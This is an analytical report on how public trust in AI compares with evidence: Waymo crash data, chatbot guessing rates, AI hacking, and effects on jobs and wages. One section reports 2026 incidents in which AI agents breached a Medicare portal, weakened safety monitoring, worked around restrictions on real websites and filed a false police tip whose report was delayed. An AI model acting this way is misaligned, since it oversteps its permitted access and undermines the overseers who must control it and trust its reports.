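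Nikolova and Angrisani also estimated which reactions could explain each gap. In medicine, lower excitement accounted for about half of the gap and greater fear for less than a tenth, whereas fear mattered most for the texts about language. If these estimates are right, reassurance about safety would do little to raise trust in the cancer detector. But the researchers did not vary excitement or fear directly, and people may feel excited about an advance because they trust it.

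*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults. Labels on AI-written text made the text seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on support for that policy.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in whoever disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An honest company therefore has a reason not to disclose its AI use unless the law makes its competitors disclose theirs.

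The same paper describes research in which detailed disclosures about AI in the news made readers check sources more often but trust the news less and subscribe less. The extra checking is an improvement if the goal is calibrated trust, though a publisher would regard the result as a failure. A government that judged a disclosure rule by whether trust rose might therefore abolish one that worked.

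In another experiment that the paper cites, people responded more favourably to an AI-generated news image when its stated purpose was to protect privacy rather than save money. This is some evidence that beliefs about who benefits from AI affect how people judge its use. But AI-generated images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs, so a good motive did not fully make up for using AI.

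### Favourable decisions and algorithmic managers

In a 2020 online experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. A favourable decision affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

An opinion poll could therefore make a biased system look fair. Suppose a lender has 800 applicants from one group and 200 from another, and the two groups are equally creditworthy. Algorithm A approves 75% of the larger group and 25% of the smaller one, or 650 people in all. Algorithm B approves 60% of each group, or 600 people. If everyone who gets a loan calls the decision fair and everyone else calls it unfair, 65% of applicants would rate A as fair and 60% would rate B as fair. An auditor who compared approval rates between the groups would find the bias in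 A.

A field experiment with American workers tested whether getting a good or bad decision from an algorithm also changes people's views of AI in government. In February 2023, researchers recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The workers could get either a $1 task or a better one for $3. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assessed their suitability for the better job, and told others that a member of the hiring team had done so. They actually assigned the jobs at random, and the two jobs were the same work under different names.

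Workers who thought an algorithm had assessed them were less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the task. But several days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey from a different employer, they were neither more nor less willing to let algorithms replace officials in decisions such as granting parole, approving visas and allocating food stamps. It made no difference whether the algorithm had given them the job they wanted. The 1,502 workers who completed the survey had apparently kept their experience separate from their views on policy.

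Many of the workers who lost out complained, some about an algorithm and some about a person. One objected that an algorithm did not know them personally, and another wrote that Danielle, the supposed member of the hiring team, had no idea who they were. The decision was random, so both were right that nobody had judged their abilities properly, but they could not have known this from the outcome.

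Information changed people's views more than experience did. Workers rated eight expert comments that were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI or, for a comparison group, about fashion. The positive comments made workers more supportive of using AI in public policy, including those who had been sceptical at the start. Compared with the fashion group, support for letting AI decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher after positive comments and 8 points lower after negative ones. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

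The experiment gives reason to doubt that people will come to accept AI in government simply because they encounter it elsewhere. People may still learn from using a tool themselves, since British adults became more positive about AI when Haslberger and colleagues encouraged them to use ChatGPT. Those adults could see whether ChatGPT helped with their tasks, while the workers could not check whether the algorithm had assessed them well.

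Workers became more supportive after reading optimistic predictions about AI and less supportive after reading pessimistic ones, although they were judging the same systems. The predictions came from a 2018 survey of experts about AI's likely consequences, so they contained no evidence of how well any system was working in 2023. Their effect therefore does not show that people's support depends on how well AI has performed.

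## Public confidence compared with measured safety and security

Driverless taxis are the best test of whether public confidence follows safety, because crashes are easier to count than most AI failures and pollsters have asked people whether these cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities.

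### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer such crashes. If both figures are right, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

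The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a result similar to Waymo's own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive puts the rate of reportable crashes at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

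To make the comparison fair, the institute's researchers discarded most of the companies' crash reports. Until 2025 the companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, and only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Many human drivers don't report even these more serious crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

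Crash and injury statistics don't cover every failure that people have good reason to complain about, such as being stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

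### Most Americans think human drivers are safer

The table shows how Americans answered the same questions in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) and YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

| Percentage of Americans who | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Think a car driven by an average person is safer to ride in | 70 | 65 |
| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in | 7 | 7 |
| Would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car | 25 | 29 |
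| Expect widespread driverless cars to increase road deaths and injuries | 42 | 34 |
| Expect them to decrease road deaths and injuries | 16 | 21 |
| Support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 24 | 31 |
| See technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis | 65 | 59 |
| See job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage | 60 | 59 |

The public and the researchers judged nearly the same thing about driverless cars, so the level of public trust can be compared with measured safety. By that comparison, Americans trust driverless cars too little. In May, 72% thought they drove more safely than a driverless car. Some of them may be right, because the average crash rate includes drunk and drowsy drivers, but to match Waymo they would need to have injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average rate.

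Their doubts may still be reasonable. Both polls came before the institute published its study in July 2026, and much of the earlier evidence came from Waymo, which has an interest in looking safe. The question was also about driverless cars in general, and nobody outside the other companies knows their cars' crash rates per mile.

Willingness to ride is a poorer measure of what people believe about safety. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 2,081 people in March 2026, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* reports that 53% would never ride in a robotaxi and 42% would still refuse if assured that it was completely safe. Better crash figures can't persuade people who object for other reasons. In YouGov's May poll, equal numbers of Americans named malfunctions and drivers' job losses as disadvantages of driverless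 taxis. Concern about malfunctions had fallen by six points since September, while concern about drivers' jobs had hardly changed. This slightly supports the view that people judge safety separately from who gains or loses economically.

Trust also depends on the stakes. In JD Power's 2026 survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% trusted one to transport children. Coleman's rule predicts this difference because the car is equally reliable on both trips, but the possible loss is much greater with children aboard.

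### Cities with and without driverless taxis

People who live where Waymo operates are more accepting of driverless taxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports another survey of more than 3,000 consumers, by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report.

| Percentage who | In Waymo's service areas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Think robotaxis should be legal | 52 | 34 |
| Would let their children ride in one (parents) | 30 | 12 |
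| Worry more about driverless technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver (women) | 56 | 69 |

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea of riding in one than people who have not. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 adults that used a broader definition of comfort and found 72% of riders comfortable with riding alone, compared with 21% of other people.

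Riding may not have caused any of this difference. Suppose that 25 of 100 people are already comfortable with driverless cars. Five of those 25 take a ride, as do two of the other 75, and nobody changes their mind. A pollster would then find that 71% of riders and 22% of non-riders were comfortable, almost exactly the gap that Batur and Pendyala found. Actual riders did differ from non-riders in age, as adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65.

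One way to reduce this problem is to compare people who have never ridden in a robotaxi. J.D. Power (2024) found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis had confidence in the technology, compared with 20% of non-riders in the general population. Seeing the cars every day may increase confidence, but robotaxi companies may also choose to launch in cities where people already like new technology.

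In San Francisco, support for driverless vehicles rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours these vehicles, but its bias could explain the rise only if that bias had grown. In GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), 30% of supporters said their reason was that the cars drive more safely than people.

Comparing cities gives no sign that people are more confident in driverless cars where Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is larger. The insurance institute found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco. Yet support rose sharply in San Francisco, while *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents of Los Angeles County doubted the cars were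 safe in spring 2026 and that only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the previous year. This comparison is a weak test because the polls asked different questions and many people in the county live outside Waymo's service area.

Residents are unlikely to learn of such differences from their own rides. At the rates implied by Waymo's figures, someone who travels 1,000 miles a year could expect an injury crash about once in 260 years with human drivers and once in 1,500 years with Waymo, so they would probably never have one with either. Passengers and pedestrians may notice whether a car brakes smoothly or runs a red light, and this could be a fair guide to its safety, but only statistics can confirm that the car is safe.

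Experience with AI-powered transport does not seem to reduce people's desire for control over it. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust it, but just as likely to want community oversight and the ability to take over the car manually. Cities may therefore still face calls for regulation after residents become familiar with the technology.

### Confidence has changed more slowly than the evidence

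Waymo's advantage in injury crashes was about the same in the institute's study of 2021–2024 (81%) as in the company's figures through June 2026 (82%), but the evidence grew from 50 million miles to more than 270 million. People who followed the record should therefore have become more confident that Waymo was safe.

Results from national surveys differ on whether this happened. JD Power's confidence index was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, although the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis but more comfortable with automated trains. The YouGov polls show opinion improving. The share who expect more deaths and injuries fell by eight points, and changes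 of less than about five points could be due to chance.

The surveys may all be accurate. JD Power's index includes whether people intend to buy a self-driving vehicle, and someone can accept robotaxis in her city without wanting to own a self-driving car. Opinion may also have started to improve only in late 2025, after the AAA Foundation's data ended.

Expanding a safe service could even reduce confidence in it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review that found that fear of driverless cars increased with the number of accidents reported. If Waymo drove ten times as far at the same level of safety, its 185 injury crashes would become about 1,850. Human drivers would have had more than 10,000 over the same distance, but people would only see reports of the crashes that happened. After the insurance institute published its study, the head of an association of state road safety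 officials warned against judging the technology by "a single viral video".

People's opinion of a company and their willingness to use its service can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during the year while more of them considered using it. Similarly, the use of AI at work grew as trust fell.

### Chatbots have no single safety ranking

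Chatbots are harder to compare with public opinion, because which product is safest depends on what researchers measure. To measure how often a model guesses, the testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share that got a wrong answer rather than a response such as "I don't know." The firm published the rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

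| Model | Maker | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These rates are the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10. Its rate is 60%, and it gives 6 wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60. Its rate is only 20%, but it gives 12 wrong answers. The first model is better for a user who wants few mistakes, while the second is better for one who needs a warning when the model can't answer correctly.

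The companies ranked differently in a test of their chatbots' answers about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

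In YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), ChatGPT was the most popular tool among Americans who had recently used generative AI, with 33.7% preferring it to every other tool. That ranking seems consistent with the voting test but not with the guessing test, in which OpenAI's model did worst. It also measures preference rather than confidence, and people may prefer ChatGPT because they already know how to use it. Asking users of each product how many of its answers they expect to be right would be a better test of confidence.

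Even with that question, confidence could easily lag behind changes in the products. YouGov published its ranking in August, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Users who had formed an opinion of ChatGPT in the summer were soon judging a product that ran on a different model, like the people who kept ranking tax assistant C last after its makers had fixed it. Makers also offer several models under one brand, and these can differ as much as the two Gemini models do.

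Users rarely find out that a chatbot has guessed, because a made-up answer looks like a correct one. In Li and Aral's experiment, invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. Someone who asks for a polling station's opening hours may discover a mistake when she arrives and finds it closed, but she will probably never check what a chatbot told her about her town's history.

### Fear of AI hacking has good grounds

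In ABC's October poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems. Events in 2026 gave them good reason. In April, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

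On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026).

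This evidence supports the public's fear, but it can't show whether 73% is the right level, because the poll counts people who see a high risk and doesn't measure the chance of an attack. A respondent might mean that AI can break into secure systems, which is now hard to dispute, or that such attacks will do serious damage, which is less certain. The same ability also helps defenders, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the selected organisations so they could secure their software.

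People did not learn about the risk from the discovery in cryptography either, because the companies announced it almost two months after the poll. Americans are right about hacking and wrong about driverless cars, as we would expect if they were wary of every kind of AI. They do make some distinctions, since far fewer saw a high risk of extinction than of hacking. But pollsters would have to repeat the same question as the evidence changes to find out whether people respond to evidence about security.

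### Opinion before and after the incidents of 2026

Several AI companies' systems took actions in 2026 that nobody had asked for. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

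American opinion of AI worsened between December 2025 and September 2026. Boudreau reports that the share viewing AI favourably fell from 49% to 42%, while the share viewing it unfavourably rose from 41% to 51%. The net score fell from +8 to −9.

Most news of the incidents came too late to explain this decline. Boudreau published the results on 17 September, before Anthropic's report and OpenAI's October disclosures. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September, so few people in the United States are likely to have heard of it when they answered. The restriction of Mythos Preview in April and some warnings from inside the industry were public in time and could have contributed.

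Attitudes to data centres changed even more over the same nine months. The share of Americans who opposed building one in their community rose from 32% to 58%, and the share who called data centres bad for the country rose from 18% to 41%. Boudreau found the most negative views of AI in the Midwest and South, where construction is most concentrated. Views were also more negative in rural areas, where a lot of construction is happening, than in cities or suburbs. Someone who expects a higher electricity bill may come to dislike AI without having heard of any incident. The election campaign and news about layoffs may also have affected views.

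Other surveys don't settle this. Overall confidence in the Rutgers survey was about the same in August 2026 as in late 2024, but Gallup found more people in 2026 than in 2025 who thought AI did more harm than good. ABC began interviewing on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, but did not ask the question that Boudreau reports, so its results cannot show a change either.

A proper test would repeat the September question and ask separately about OpenAI, Anthropic and companies that had disclosed no incidents. If only the two companies that reported incidents lost trust, the incidents or their disclosure would probably be the cause. If every company lost about the same amount, people might be blaming the whole industry, or the cause might be something else, such as data centres.

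Even a fall in trust right after the October reports would reflect publicity more than danger, because most of OpenAI's 19 cases were already months old. By October, both companies had also tightened their controls. Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI had stopped giving models live internet access during its most advanced training. Someone who lost trust in October might therefore have an accurate view of the companies' precautions in June but not of their current ones.

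Officials objected to more than the direct harm. Australia's prime minister called the effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). After Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, a failure shows a lack of ability, while keeping quiet about it suggests a lack of integrity, so a delay can damage trust even when the failure did little harm.

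### Countries with more regulation do not always have more trust

People might also have more trust in regulators with stronger laws or more expertise. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) offers some support for this. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU has the AI Act, while the United States has no comparable general law. But the Act's main duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force, so people were judging the EU's promises or its general reputation. Some respondents were Europeans rating their own institutions.

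In the Ipsos survey, Britons trusted their government to regulate AI about as much as Canadians did, although Britain already had the kind of online safety and data protection laws that Canada proposed only in 2026. But these laws are not mainly about AI, and respondents may have been rating their politicians more than their regulators.

Opinion about driverless cars does not match national experience very well either. In June 2026, 29% of Londoners supported introducing driverless passenger vehicles and 42% opposed it, according to the Greater London Authority. Americans were more opposed, although only they had a safety record from their own country. In May, YouGov found 31% of them in favour of driverless taxis in their own town and 51% against. However, London should be compared with other large cities. Britons as a whole were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries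 feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy.

Caution can be sensible where there is no local safety record. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that residents would accept Waymo's tests only with a human driver behind the wheel. Most of Waymo's evidence comes from cities with mild winters, so a low crash rate in Phoenix is limited evidence about safety on snowy streets in Toronto.

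It is even harder to test whether people trust safer companies more. Polls usually ask about "AI companies" or "big technology companies" as a group, so they cannot show whether people trust a company more when it has a good independent safety rating. Such ratings should be easiest to produce for driverless cars, but only one driverless car company publishes the necessary data.

### Whether disclosure penalises open companies

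American companies have to report crashes of their driverless cars, but not how far the cars have driven. The insurance institute counted 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles that people would normally have reported to the police, 50 involving its former rival Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Waymo had the most crashes, but its cars crash less often than human drivers, which researchers know because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The institute could not calculate a crash rate for any of the other companies.

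Publishing its mileage therefore helped Waymo, but only with people who look at rates. It may also have helped Waymo's rivals, because polls ask most Americans about "driverless cars" in general. A good record at Waymo could raise trust in a company that publishes nothing, and a bad crash at that company could lower trust in Waymo. GrowSF says that incidents involving Cruise contributed to San Franciscans' earlier doubts about all driverless vehicles.

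The data on incidents at AI companies have a similar problem, because OpenAI's 19 cases are a count without a rate. Suppose one company's agents carry out 10 million tasks and cause 20 incidents, of which it finds and publishes 18. A competitor's agents carry out 2 million tasks and cause 10 incidents, but it barely looks for them and publishes 2. The competitor's agents cause incidents two and a half times as often per task, but the published counts make the more careful company appear nine times as dangerous. If customers responded to those counts, they would move to the less safe product, and both companies would have a reason to search less carefully.

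Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers in this way. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, but admitting a failure is different from admitting the use of a tool. Customers may also assume a silent company has something to hide, especially after a competitor publishes its own failures. The complaints from Australia and Philadelphia suggest a company can lose more by reporting late than by reporting at once.

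A duty to report failures would reduce the disadvantage honest companies face, because no company could gain by staying silent. To be useful, the reports would have to include the amount of use as well as the number of failures. For driverless cars, this means miles driven without a human at the wheel. For AI agents, it might mean the number of tasks. But tasks range from renaming a file to running a company's accounts, so regulators would also need to classify them by how much harm a mistake could do. Regulators would also have to check how hard each company looks for failures, since companies can't report failures they haven't found.

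## Public expectations compared with measured gains for workers and businesses

People's expectations about AI and the economy are harder to check than their beliefs about driverless cars. The 71% of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs were predicting the next 20 years, most of which are still to come. For now, researchers can check only whether jobs, pay and profits have begun to change as people expect, and whether the people with the most reason to worry are the ones who are worried.

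### Young people and their first jobs

The clearest change so far is that employers hire fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, measured this with records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

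Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in the exposed occupations, there were now 89, but there would have been 110 if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. The study's headline figure is this 19% shortfall, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

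Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss them more often, so the 19% is not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused this. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer this objection fairly well. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed occupations was 18 percentage points both before and after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

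Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. With all their adjustments it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a slump in graduate hiring for any reason would look like an effect of AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT.

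The most persuasive evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to the model, but not where they mostly worked with it. Interest rates would not produce that pattern. Even so, the researchers describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

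French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, used official records of permanent contracts. The researchers used a language model to rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, given the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work requires. The table gives the changes for people aged 21 to 29 between November 2022 and March 2026, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

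| Permanent contracts | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Started | −28% | −7.5% |
| Ended | −23% | −6% |

Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include translators, journalists and economic analysts. But fewer young people leave these occupations as well, so the workforce does not necessarily shrink. Suppose a company has 100 young employees, and each year 20 leave and it hires 20. If both numbers fall to 15, it still has 100 young employees but hires five fewer people a year. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. A minister could therefore truthfully say that AI has not reduced employment, even though graduates are right that jobs have become harder to find.

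Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in a November 2026 study, which found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak economy, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, find that the deterioration in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. This is consistent with the Statistics Canada study, because few teenagers compete for AI-exposed jobs such as translator or analyst.

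These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a weak economy can reduce hiring everywhere while AI reduces it further in some occupations. In France, hiring also fell in the occupations least exposed to AI. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes this combination in Sweden, where a weaker economy accounts for most of the fall in job advertisements but young people in particular find it harder to get AI-related work. The Bank of Canada also found that unemployed people had more trouble getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, although workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. Statistics Canada's result is good evidence against a large effect on all young Canadians, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect on graduates who want office jobs.

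### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

Companies blamed AI for 208,000 US layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

The count could be too high, because companies choose which reason to give. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. The Globe and Mail notes that Amazon admitted its cuts reversed overhiring during the pandemic. The French finance ministry's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI, in which case AI causes the layoffs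 but does none of the former employees' work.

The count could also be too low. A company that stops replacing people who leave has nothing to announce, and both the American and French studies suggest that most of the change has happened this way. Managers may also keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Since the errors run in both directions and nobody knows their size, 208,000 can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum.

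Goldman Sachs also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. The difference between this figure and the layoffs total, 111,000, is not the net number of jobs AI has created. The layoffs total covers three and a half years, during which many of those people found other work, while the construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one time. The two figures also cover different workers. Goldman sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, and few laid-off designers will become electricians. Many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

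News reports probably give people a distorted idea of AI's economic effects, but not necessarily one that is too gloomy. Layoffs blamed on AI make headlines, while only friends and parents hear about a graduate who sends 200 applications without getting a reply.

### What the labour share can and cannot show

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to employees as pay and benefits. In the United States it was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). The article says 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a labour share below half.

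This does not necessarily confirm the view of the half of American workers who told Groundwork that business owners and executives would get most of the benefit from AI, because the labour share can fall for very different reasons. Suppose a small town has only two businesses, a design studio and an AI company.

| | Total income | Pay and benefits | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design studio | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | 60% |
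| AI company | $200,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| Whole town | $1,200,000 | $640,000 | 53% |

If the AI company triples in size and the studio stays the same, the town's income rises to $1.6 million and total pay rises to $720,000. The labour share falls to 45%, although nobody's pay has been cut and the AI company's wage bill has tripled. Suppose instead that the AI company does not grow, and the studio uses its software to replace two designers who earned $50,000 each and keeps their pay as profit. Total pay falls to $540,000 out of $1.2 million in income, and the labour share is again 45%.

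In the first version of the town, workers got $80,000 of the extra $400,000. They may well think that is too little, but they are better off than before. In the second version, workers lost $100,000. An economist who saw only the 45% figure could not tell which version it came from.

There are further reasons not to attribute the American figure to AI. The labour share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT appeared, from around 58% in 1970 to the low fifties. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, the market power of large companies and older kinds of automation, all of which may still be reducing it. Gross domestic income also includes taxes on imports, so higher tariffs reduce the labour share even if they leave wages and profits unchanged.

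Depreciation also makes the labour share harder to interpret. The chips in a data centre lose much of their value within a few years, and national accounts include this loss in gross income but not in pay. A boom in data centres can therefore lower the labour share before the owners make any profit. To isolate AI's effect, economists would have to remove depreciation and taxes, then check whether the share fell more in industries that use AI heavily than in similar ones that don't.

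INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while value added, the industry's output minus what it buys from others, has risen. The second version of the town would look like this, with fewer people producing more value. But the remaining programmers could be earning more, and the fall in employment may partly reflect software companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic.

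### Wages and prices

Pay has not noticeably fallen for workers exposed to AI, although one might expect it to if AI were already greatly reducing demand for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted how many young people they employ, but not young workers' base pay. An article by the European Central Bank found that AI had widened the gap in American employment growth between occupations at high and low risk of replacement. thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*, which summarises the article, reports that no gap in wages followed.

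These results are only partly reassuring. Wage statistics leave out people who were never hired, so average pay can hold steady while fewer people are employed. If employers turn away the least experienced applicants, who would have been paid the least, the average may rise. Base pay also excludes bonuses. Stable pay in exposed occupations does not mean that workers share in the gains, since a programmer who produces more for the same salary has received none of them.

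Workers could still gain as customers if AI made things cheaper. In Magistro and colleagues' experiment, lower prices did more than anything else to make automation seem fair. But Genre and Parpais (2026) report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France expected no significant fall in their selling prices over the next three years. The same firms expected larger productivity gains and slightly fewer employees. If output per worker rises and prices do not fall, the gain must go to profits, higher pay for the remaining staff, or software vendors. The firms may be wrong about prices, because competition can force them to make cuts they did not plan.

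Some gains to consumers never appear in prices or incomes. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 is $30 better off, and someone who uses a free one may gain more. National accounts record only the $20, and polls about who gains from AI "at work" would not measure the rest either. This benefit reaches people who own no shares, but it gives them no money for expenses such as rent, and it goes to people who already use AI.

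### Businesses that sell AI, supply it or only use it

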